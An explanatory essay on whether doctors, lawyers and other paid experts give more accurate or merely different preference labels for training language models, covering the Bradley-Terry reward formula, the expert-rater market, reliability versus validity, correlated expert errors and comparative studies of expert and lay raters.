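# Do expert raters give more accurate preference labels, or only different ones?

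## What is a preference label, and why are professionals now paid to give them?

A preference label records which of two or more answers from a language model a rater judged better, overall or on one aspect such as accuracy or tone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. A model with only this training often invents facts or fails to do what the user wanted. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which much of the information about what makes a good answer comes from preference labels.

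Early raters were mostly people without training in the subjects they judged. Developers now also pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals several times as much to judge answers in their own fields. A doctor's label on a medical answer may be more accurate than a patient's, or it may reflect what doctors happen to care about or currently believe. Both possibilities look the same in the data, because in either case the doctor and the patient picked different answers.

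### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a feverish child needs a doctor tonight, and the model produces two answers. Answer A advises watching the child at home and lists the signs that would call for a visit. Answer B advises going to the emergency room at once. A rater picks A, and that choice is the preference label. The choice does not by itself change the model.

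What happens next is easiest to follow in InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts for which no human gave a label. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

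A rater's choice therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model. If raters tend to prefer long answers, or answers that send people to the emergency room, the reward model learns that preference and applies it to thousands of answers that no rater ever read.

After this training, the contractors preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, not to any broader notion of human values.

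Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers instead of writing them, which is that judging an answer is far easier than producing one. People can tell which of two poems about a goldfish is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. This is surely true of goldfish poems, but it is less obvious for answers about drug doses. The worse answer may read just as well and differ only in one wrong number, which the rater would have to recognise as wrong.

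### The Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model gives every answer a single number. To train it on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects two such numbers with the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other. Nearly all of them use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B to the same question, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a difference of 0 and a probability of one half.

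Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. The model predicts that a rater will choose A about 82 times in 100. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from known labels. The developers adjust the reward model to make the labels in its training data as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B. Less probable labels lead to larger corrections, so a vote for B pushes the gap between the scores about four and a half times as hard as a vote for A, in the opposite direction. The scores stop changing when the votes' opposing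 effects balance.

The formula has no term for the rater. If 82 of every 100 labels on the fever question favour A, training gives the reward model a gap of 1.5 between the scores for A and B. The gap would be the same whether every rater was unsure but leaned towards A, or 82 parents firmly chose A and 18 paediatricians firmly chose B. After training, nobody can tell from the scores which of these groups supplied the labels.

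Lambert objects to the single number on broader grounds. One score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the rater's culture and the layout of the rater's screen. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947) justifies describing a person's preferences with one number, but only if the preferences obey certain axioms, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert thinks the preferences RLHF collects satisfy essentially none of these axioms. They drift during labelling and depend on how the question is worded.

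### Who gives the labels, and in what form

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the early hiring standard, which called for labellers with a suitable level of education and excellent English, but not subject knowledge. Much of this work still goes to ordinary gig workers. AlgorithmWatch contacted over 200 data workers on four continents for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* and interviewed more than 50 contractors in depth. Nearly all of those it spoke to had written prompts for language models or evaluated their outputs.

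Users give preference labels too, often without thinking of it as work. Some ChatGPT users have been shown two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, vote for one of two answers or call a tie. Other products collect only a thumbs up or down. These raters are the closest to the end user, who asks the question and uses the answer, but they have no particular way to check whether the answer they like is true.

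Credentialed professionals are the newer group, and they contribute in several ways. The simplest is the pairwise choice that crowdworkers also make. Robbie Hiser, a music producer who trains models on the side, said in CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* that he gets two versions of the same lyric and gives feedback on them.

Corrections go further, because the expert changes the answer. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford, told CNN's Hadas Gold that she asks a model questions as a patient would and as a doctor would. When a reply strikes her as misleading, alarmist or not quite safe, she writes a better one. Other experts write the whole answer themselves. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes an OpenAI project that paid at least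 300 people $100 an hour to answer doctoral-level questions. One question was about ways to test genetic variants on a budget of under $50,000. Each question took about two hours on average.

Experts may also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam for human lawyers. Gold reports that experts at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI laboratories, write a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade the model's responses, and that the model is then trained to get good grades. A rubric also produces a preference label, since the higher-scoring of two answers is treated as the preferred one. Unlike a bare choice between answers, a rubric records at least some of the reasons for the preference, which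 is useful because another doctor or a patient could then object to them.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

There is more public information about Mercor than about any other company in this field, but most of it comes from Mercor itself. The company began in 2023 as a recruiting platform and moved into training data when AI developers asked it for professionals. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year and paid out about $2 million a day. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put the daily sum at more than $4 million. The figures are not fully consistent (in February the chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN "more than $1 million"), but payments have clearly grown. By autumn the company counted over 100,000 people in its network.

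Its competitors have grown as well. Handshake, formerly a job site for graduates, increased its annualised AI training revenue from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year, according to two people who spoke to The Information. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook gave CNN an estimate of at least $17 billion for the value of the whole industry.

AI laboratories pay more for raters with professional credentials. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers in general. Foody estimates that demand is three to four times what his company can supply. Some offers are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports a rate of $400 for a civil rights attorney and adds that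 experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

Many of these people do this work as a second job. Melania Poonacha, a physician in San Francisco, works 50 to 60 hours a week on hospital night shifts and about ten more for Mercor on her days off, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. She told CBS that on one project she and others trained a model to interpret laboratory results.

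The industry justifies this spending by saying that models now answer questions lay raters cannot check. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, chatbots trained on ordinary ratings became very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for serious work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs, and a model can use that test to improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis, so developers set out to create one. They have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields consists of.

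Contrary Research, which writes for investors and so has good reason to favor this argument, makes the same case for specific professions, saying that physicians have to evaluate clinical reasoning and lawyers have to assess how an answer applies precedent. Academic researchers have faced the problem too. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that handle images. One of their main difficulties was finding people who could judge college-level answers in 30 subjects, and they paid these experts $250 an hour.

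Even experts may struggle to stay ahead of the models. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for the data company Surge AI. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and that the latest ChatGPT then answers them in half an hour.

### A better measurement, or a measurement of something else

The pay gap rests on an assumption that people in the trade seldom spell out. They assume that an answer has one underlying quality, that every label is a noisy measurement of it, and that an expert's label has less noise. In the formula, the doctor and the parent share the same r, and the parent just makes more mistakes about it. If that is right, replacing parents with doctors improves the data, and the only drawback is the higher pay.

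On the rival view, the doctor has a different r. Doctors may put more weight on the rare catastrophe and parents on a clear instruction at two in the morning, and each may apply their own standard without error. Adding doctors would then make the labels more consistent but move them away from what parents want. In its standing advertisement, *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, Mercor promises physicians that "your standards and expertise become the rubric", which does not distinguish their expertise from their standards.

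The dispute is about what psychologists and statisticians have long called reliability and validity. Reliability is how much raters agree with one another, or with themselves when they rate the same items again. Validity is how closely a measurement matches what it is supposed to measure. If a bathroom scale shows 73 kilos three times in a row for someone who weighs 70, its readings are reliable but not valid. Similarly, a panel of doctors who all pick the same answer are reliable, but the answer may still be wrong because they could share a mistaken belief.

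Establishing validity directly requires a ground truth, a standard for the right label that does not depend on the raters being tested. For a preference label, this could be a proof, a test result or what later happened to a patient. Many of the questions that professionals grade have no such standard, which is why the laboratories hired them.

Comedy is the clearest case. Mercor hired writers from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier, and they wrote many jokes and rubrics. But Foody told CNN that humour varies from place to place. His solution was experts who know what counts as a joke in each place. He thereby concedes that there is no single standard of funniness by which an expert could judge jokes more accurately.

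Medicine and law lie somewhere between comedy and arithmetic, and often one answer mixes the two kinds of judgment. Chiao's own complaints about model replies do so. Whether a reply is misleading depends largely on facts that a physician knows and a parent may not. Whether it is alarmist depends also on how much worry is worth how much safety, and there a parent has some standing to disagree with her. (The difference between a knowledge gap and a weighting difference, in short, can run through a single label.)

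Yasunaga and colleagues built a version of this distinction into how they collected their general-purpose labels. Three annotators first judged separately whether each of two answers was correct, then which was better. The researchers filed a pair under correctness if the majority found only one answer correct, and under preference if it found both correct or both wrong. For the exam questions, they had an answer key as ground truth, but only for the final answer. The experts also read the reasoning, and the researchers threw out 40% of those pairs because an answer matched the key but its reasoning was faulty. The only evidence that the experts were right about these faults is their own judgment.

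## How can a more accurate label be told from a merely different one?

The Bradley-Terry formula starts from a score for each whole answer and leaves open where the scores come from. To see what an expert might change, it helps to take the score apart. Suppose a rater compares two answers on several features, such as correctness, completeness, clarity and tone. On each feature the rater forms an impression of how far answer A leads or trails answer B. The rater multiplies each impression by how much that feature matters to them, adds up the results and picks the answer that comes out ahead, with some randomness:

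P(A preferred to B) = σ((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / t)

Each x is how far ahead A seems to the rater on one feature, and is negative if A seems behind. Each w is the weight the rater puts on that feature, and t is the amount of noise in the choice.

An expert can differ from a lay rater in what she notices, what she values, and how consistently she chooses. A doctor may notice a wrong dose that a parent overlooks. She may also care more about correctness and less about tone, or choose more consistently because she guesses less.

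Better perception makes a label more accurate. Lower noise usually does too, but only if the rater already leans toward the right answer. A consistent rater who has missed an error will pick the wrong answer more often. A change in weights only makes the label different, unless there is an independent reason to call one set of weights right, such as the developer's instructions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of labels for training reward models, raters could call an answer "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity only if the two answers were equally correct. A rater who let clarity outweigh correctness made a mistake, because the developer had already chosen the weights.

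### Three raters and two identical labels

Suppose the parent of the feverish child asks how much medicine to give. Answer A states the right dose in one terse line. Answer B explains every step clearly but gets the dose wrong. A scores 1 higher than B on correctness and 1 lower on clarity, and the noise t is 1 for everyone.

A paediatrician gives correctness a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1. Her total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, so she picks A with probability σ(1), or about 0.73.

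Maria, a parent, has the same weights but doesn't know the usual doses. B's dose seems a little high to her, and she perceives only a quarter of the difference in correctness. Her total is 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so she will usually choose the answer with the wrong dose.

Paul, another parent, knows that B's dose is wrong. He plans to read the dose off the bottle and mostly wants the steps, so he gives correctness a weight of only 0.5. His total is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, so he also picks A with probability 0.38.

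| Rater | Share of the correctness gap perceived | Weight on correctness | Weight on clarity | Chance of picking A | Chance after learning that B's dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrician | all | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Maria | a quarter | 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Paul | all | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Maria has a knowledge gap and Paul has a weighting difference, but their labels are the same. Only the product of weight and perceived difference affects the choice, and that product is 0.5 for both Maria (2 × 0.25) and Paul (0.5 × 1). If Maria always perceives a quarter of any difference in correctness, she and Paul will have the same chance of picking A on every pair, so collecting more labels wouldn't help tell her knowledge gap from his weighting difference.

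In economics, Manski (2004) pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* that people's choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and he recommended asking people directly how probable they think various outcomes are. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the same problem in RLHF when a human sees only part of what an AI system did. Its proofs that a learning system can infer the right reward from the human's comparisons assume that the system has an accurate model of what the human believes about the unseen part.

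Noise, by contrast, only moves a rater's choices closer to chance. If the paediatrician is tired and her t rises to 2, her chance of picking A falls from 0.73 to 0.62, and it will not fall below 0.5 however tired she gets. Noise alone therefore can't explain why most parents like Maria pick B. But it can be mistaken for indifference, because doubling t has the same effect as halving all the weights. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels carry no signal, because the person giving them had no preference to report.

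The model also assumes that raters add up an answer's qualities, and some may not. A paediatrician might reject any answer with a wrong dose, however clear it is, and consider clarity only when both doses are right. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses simulations to study raters who go by their top priority in this way. Weights learned from such raters' choices tend to exaggerate the importance of that priority. The weights in the example are best read as a summary of what a rater tends to do.

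One common approach is to sort whole tasks by the kind of disagreement they produce. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or other errors, and "signal" if raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to a whole task, because one task can produce both kinds of disagreement. In the fever question, Maria and Paul both disagree with the paediatrician about the same two answers, but only Maria is missing something.

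### Comparing labels with the truth

A dosing chart can settle which answer has the right dose, but raters' labels can be checked against it only if the raters were asked that question. Maria and Paul both choose B 62% of the time when asked which answer is better, so a researcher who scored those choices against the chart would conclude that the two know equally little about the dose. But if they were asked which dose is right, Paul would say A and Maria would be unsure.

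The standard also has to be independent of the people who run the project. Companies often check raters against "gold" labels that the developers wrote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that this tests how well raters reproduce the designers' judgments. A doctor whose correct label differed from a mistaken gold label would be marked wrong.

The most thorough attempt to separate perception from weights comes from medicine. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where chance largely determined which radiologist read which image. For each radiologist, they calculated the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia and the share who went home undiagnosed and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

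Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If all the radiologists had read the images equally well and differed only in how much they feared missing a case, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer. Some must therefore have been worse at reading the images. Differences in skill explained an estimated 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

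Their definition of skill is useful for preference labels too. One radiologist is more skilled than another if her information would lead to better decisions however one weighs the two possible errors, missing a sick patient and treating a healthy one. Maria, Paul and the paediatrician would all want this kind of improvement. The definition doesn't rank every pair of raters, though, because a doctor may be better at recognising a wrong dose and a parent better at noticing that a sentence will confuse someone at two in the morning.

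Chan and colleagues also show how poor perception can look like a preference. On average, the radiologists treated a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Given that weighting, a radiologist who can't read images well is right to diagnose pneumonia more often. A parent who can't tell which dose is correct might likewise prefer whichever answer says to call a pharmacist. That choice would look like a preference for caution, but the preference could disappear once the parent knew the correct dose.

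The main limit is incomplete outcome data. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia, so the researchers saw the truth only for patients whom the radiologists didn't diagnose. They had to fill in the rest with a model. The published version, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), claims only that skill and preferences can be "partially identified". Preference labels have a similar gap, because if the parent follows answer A, nobody finds out what would have happened with answer B.

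### Telling the lay rater and asking again

A researcher can also tell Maria and Paul that B's dose is wrong and ask them to choose again. Maria now sees the full difference in correctness, and her probability of choosing A rises to 0.73, the same as the paediatrician's. Paul already knew about the error, so his stays at 0.38. If half of all lay raters were like Maria and half like Paul, the share choosing A would rise from 38% to about 55%. Roughly half of the original difference between parents and experts would then have been due to a knowledge gap.

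This test requires the correction to be true, but it doesn't require a complete theory of what a good answer is. If the paediatrician is wrong about the dose, telling Maria will pass on the mistake, and her new label will look like independent support for it. Maria may also defer to the paediatrician without understanding the point. A warning about the dose may lead Paul to think he should care more about correctness, which would change his weights as well as his information.

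Raters may also change their labels without having learned anything. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when the researchers had swapped their preferences, which suggests that raters like these could easily choose differently on a second pass. A proper test therefore needs a comparison group that labels the same answers twice without the correction.

Political scientists have worked for decades on a version of this test, asking how people's preferences would change "if they knew more" (post on Econlib, 2008). *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reviews three ways to find out.

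Some survey questions are hard enough that uninformed people answer "don't know", and the researchers then exclude those people. The remaining respondents may be better informed, but they are no longer representative, because the excluded people come mostly from particular social groups with their own needs and values. A laboratory that replaces parents with paediatricians as raters has the same problem.

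In a deliberative poll, the organisers give a representative sample of ordinary people a few days of high-quality information and then see whether their views change. Ahlstrom-Vij, following the political scientist Scott Althaus, doubts that this is long enough, since well-informed people also have habits of thinking and background knowledge that take years to build up. The same doubt applies to telling Maria about one wrong dose, because she still doesn't see the answer as a paediatrician does.

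Althaus's own method, used in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), is a simulation. Researchers ask people about their policy preferences, test their political knowledge and record traits such as income, education, party and religion. They fit a statistical model that predicts each person's preference from the test score and these traits. Then they set everyone's score to the maximum, leave the other traits unchanged and calculate new predictions. In effect, the model estimates a poorly informed person's "enlightened" preference from the views of well-informed people who resemble them in other ways.

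According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus's later work found an average shift of 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. The collective figure is presumably smaller because many individual shifts cancel out. Both shifts are large enough to matter, but they also suggest that much political disagreement would remain if people were better informed.

However, these simulations compare different people rather than following the same people as they learn, so the result depends on which traits the researcher holds fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij's own example is the 2016 British referendum on EU membership. In a survey of 2,194 people, 49.4% supported remaining in the EU, and his main model estimated that 54.5% would have done so if everyone had been fully informed. When he also held people's authoritarian leanings fixed, that figure fell to 51.9%, which roughly halved the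 estimated effect of knowledge.

Which estimate is better depends on whether authoritarian leanings are part of a person's values or partly result from being poorly informed. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks knowledge can affect whether such leanings develop, so he prefers to leave them out. That view is reasonable, but it can't be derived from the data. Anyone comparing doctors with parents this way would have to decide whether a doctor's fear of rare catastrophes reflects her knowledge or her values.

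### Labelling each aspect separately

A developer can also ask raters for more than one label, without changing what they know. Maria and Paul would first say which answer is more correct, then which is clearer, and finally which is better. Paul would mark A as more correct and still choose B. Maria would see little difference in correctness. This disagreement would show up in their separate labels but not in their overall choices. Coyne recommends splitting labels this way for another reason, which is that raters supply evidence on some aspects and exercise a kind of authority on others.

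However, raters may not be able to judge the aspects separately. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models in late 2023. After each conversation, participants also judged how factual, helpful or creative their favourite answer was. They tended to judge longer answers as more factual. Their judgements of factuality had almost no relation to the density of numbers and names, which the study used as a rough measure of factual content. These associations were small, but they show that a label for correctness records the rater's impression. Maria might mark B as more correct because it is longer and explains more.

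Asking raters directly how much weight they give each quality has a similar difficulty. Participants who said they valued a quality, such as factuality, did not reliably favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measure of it. They did, however, give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. People seem to know something about their own weights, but those weights apply to the qualities they perceive, which may not be the ones a researcher can measure from the text.

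### Having experts relabel

Experts can also label the pairs that lay raters have already judged, without seeing the earlier labels. Asking them to choose on the parents' behalf reveals more than asking which answer they prefer themselves, which only confirms that paediatricians tend to pick A and parents tend to pick B. Suppose Maria and Paul each write down what they want from an answer, and the paediatrician applies those priorities to what she knows about the dose. She would usually pick A for Maria and B for Paul. The difference between Maria's own label and the one the paediatrician gives for her then reflects a gap in knowledge.

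This depends on the doctor setting her own priorities aside, which may be hard. She might decide that Paul can't mean it, and choose A for him too.

Having an expert label the same pair again measures the noise in her labels, but low agreement doesn't necessarily mean she is incompetent. In the example, the paediatrician judges the two answers to be close and picks A with probability 0.73 each time, so her two labels will match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found this pattern when people chose repeatedly between the same pairs of patients. Their answers were less stable when the two patients had close scores, calculated from each person's estimated weights.

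### Why agreement among experts is not enough

Agreement among several experts is a sign of reliability, but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, cautions against reading it as an absolute measure of quality. There is still a serious argument for trusting a majority, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

Suppose every expert has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, so that one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the panel grows. If each expert is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. All five would be wrong only about once in 400 questions, so a unanimous panel would be very good evidence.

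Now suppose the five paediatricians all learned dosing from one textbook, which is right on 70% of questions, and always follow it. Each is still right 70% of the time, but so is the panel, and a panel of five hundred would do no better. They would also agree on every question, including the 30% they get wrong.

Even when experts work separately and never influence one another, they can make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Dietrich and List argue that even ordinary jurors violate Condorcet's independence condition, because they all judge from the same body of evidence. Doctors share both the evidence in front of them and much of their training.

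Looking only at questions on which the textbook is wrong may make the experts' remaining errors independent, but on those questions the experts are no longer better than chance. If each has a 20% chance of having read something newer and getting the answer right, a majority of five will be right only about 6% of the time, so adding experts makes the labels worse.

Raters on real panels make errors that are neither fully independent nor fully shared. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten LLM judges, which are language models that score answers in place of humans. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors, and calculated that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, the raters count for about n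 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which here is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would count for fewer than five independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a panel so strongly correlated that its best single member did better than the majority. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong about once in 67. These figures don't measure how strongly doctors' errors are correlated, but they show that a moderate correlation can make a unanimous panel much less convincing.

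The theorem doesn't apply to differences in weights, because it requires a correct answer that exists independently of the votes. If every paediatrician on a panel cares twice as much about correctness as about clarity, their agreement shows what paediatricians care about, but it gives Paul no reason to think he has made a mistake.

Hossain and colleagues suggest first testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. The same test could work for doctors, provided someone has established the right answers without relying on the doctors' shared beliefs.

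## What do experts and laypeople each look for in an answer?

A common account is that experts care whether an answer is correct, complete and in line with professional standards, while laypeople care whether it is clear and pleasant to read. That would be a weighting difference, but some laypeople who pick the friendlier answer may have missed an error, as Maria did.

Few studies have asked experts and laypeople to judge the same answers, and fewer have asked both groups for their reasons. In these studies, experts catch errors that laypeople miss, but they also care a good deal about clarity and tone, sometimes more than laypeople seem to.

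### Dietitians, psychologists and a machine judge

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, a widely cited comparison that uses models that are now old. Each group read 25 prompts from its own field, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose the better answer overall. The experts also compared the answers on narrower aspects such as accuracy, clarity and personalisation, and briefly explained each choice. GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, made the same comparisons. In a follow-up, ten lay raters per field made only the overall choice.

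The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. The dietitians agreed with the LLM judge 64% of the time and the psychologists 60%, while the lay raters in both fields agreed with it 80% of the time. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, its agreement with the real experts rose by four percentage points and its agreement with the lay raters fell by four.

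Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge resembles laypeople because developers trained such models mostly on laypeople's labels. That is plausible, but the researchers compared each group only with the judge and don't report how often lay raters and experts agreed with each other. With only two answers to choose from, the dietetics results are consistent with agreement between the two groups anywhere from 44% to 84%. It would be 84% if the dietitians disagreed with the judge on every prompt where the lay raters did, plus a few more. In that case the lay raters would have agreed with the dietitians at least as often as the dietitians agreed among themselves.

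The percentages also rest on a small sample. All the figures for overall agreement with the judge are multiples of 4%, which is what one group verdict on each of 25 prompts would produce. If the researchers counted this way, the gap between lay raters and experts is four prompts in dietetics and five in mental health. They report the gap as highly significant, but it is hard to put much weight on so few prompts. The results for single aspects rest on even fewer data points, about ten questions each. The judge's agreement with psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40% when it took the role of an expert, a change of roughly three questions.

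### Experts care about clarity and tone too

The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. Many fit the usual account. One dietitian rejected a misleading statement about the risks of carbohydrates, and another thought an answer should have warned a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

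But the same experts also wanted plain words, good organisation, a warm tone and not too much text, and often a suggestion to see a professional. One psychologist praised an answer as "short, sweet, and to the point", worrying that the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and that more information could cause needless anxiety. This preference for brevity rests on clinical knowledge, although the usual account would attribute it to laypeople. A lay rater who picked the longer answer might not know about that risk, or might know and still want the information.

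The LLM judge tended to treat more detail as greater clarity. The lay raters mostly agreed with the judge, so they may have liked detail too, but nobody asked them to explain their choices. The study therefore provides very little evidence about what laypeople look for.

In a Dutch study, professionals were more critical of tone than users were. Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, tested a system that gives lifestyle advice to cancer patients and survivors through a diary app. Nineteen users each rated advice based on their own diary, and six cancer information specialists rated 50 pieces of advice. On a five-point scale, the users rated the tone 4.32 on average and the specialists rated it 3.73. In about a quarter of their 79 remarks, the specialists raised concerns about tone and language, for example that the advice was condescending or too direct. In another 22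 remarks, they objected that the Dutch was too difficult, though users had described the advice as easy to understand.

Ng and colleagues suggest that the app's users may be better educated than the patients the specialists usually meet. If so, the two groups could have had the same priorities but pictured different readers. The comparison is loose, because the groups did not rate the same set of answers and the specialists barely agreed with one another about tone. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that professionals neglect tone.

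Experts and laypeople sometimes prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists answer the public. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and did not tell raters beforehand that some answers came from AI. The 150 users and 23 licensed therapists both rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found the AI answers more professionally acceptable.

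The therapists' result is weaker than the users'. Only three of the therapists' 18 comparisons pass the strict threshold that Wang and colleagues give for running so many tests, whereas all 15 of the users' comparisons do. Even so, the results show no sign that professional training reversed the ranking. Both groups rated the AI answers clearer than the therapists' answers, although a standard readability formula scored the AI answers as harder to read. The clarity ratings reflect the raters' impressions, as did the factuality ratings in the earlier study by Chen and colleagues.

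### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and laypeople differ most sharply when they judge literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers trained in master of fine arts (MFA) programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The readers judged how well each excerpt was written and how well it matched the author's style.

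In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table gives the odds ratios for both rounds, with the share of choices that went to the AI in brackets. Kappa (κ) measures agreement within each group, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI | κ, prompted | κ, fine-tuned |
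|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| General, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. These ratios make the preference look stronger than it is, because they divide the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. If readers pick the AI with probability p, the odds ratio is (p / (1 − p))², the square of the ordinary odds. When readers pick the AI 74% of the time, the ordinary odds are about 2.85 to 1, but the odds ratio is about 8.

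When the AI was only prompted, the trained readers clearly preferred the human writers, while the general readers saw no difference in style but thought the AI wrote better. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing, though the general readers did so by a wider margin.

It is tempting to treat the trained readers as right and the general readers as careless, since the trained readers agreed with one another far more. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though, because noise alone would not have taken the general readers past 50% to 57%. Agreement among the trained readers could also come from similar schooling. They had all passed through writing programmes, and the same people had written the human excerpts, although none of them rated their own. (Loyalty to fellow writers doesn't explain much either, given that they preferred the AI in the second round.)

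As with jokes, there is no ground truth, since prizes, sales and reviews are also readers' judgments. Style is slightly different because an excerpt can be compared with the author's books, but the study used readers' judgments for that too.

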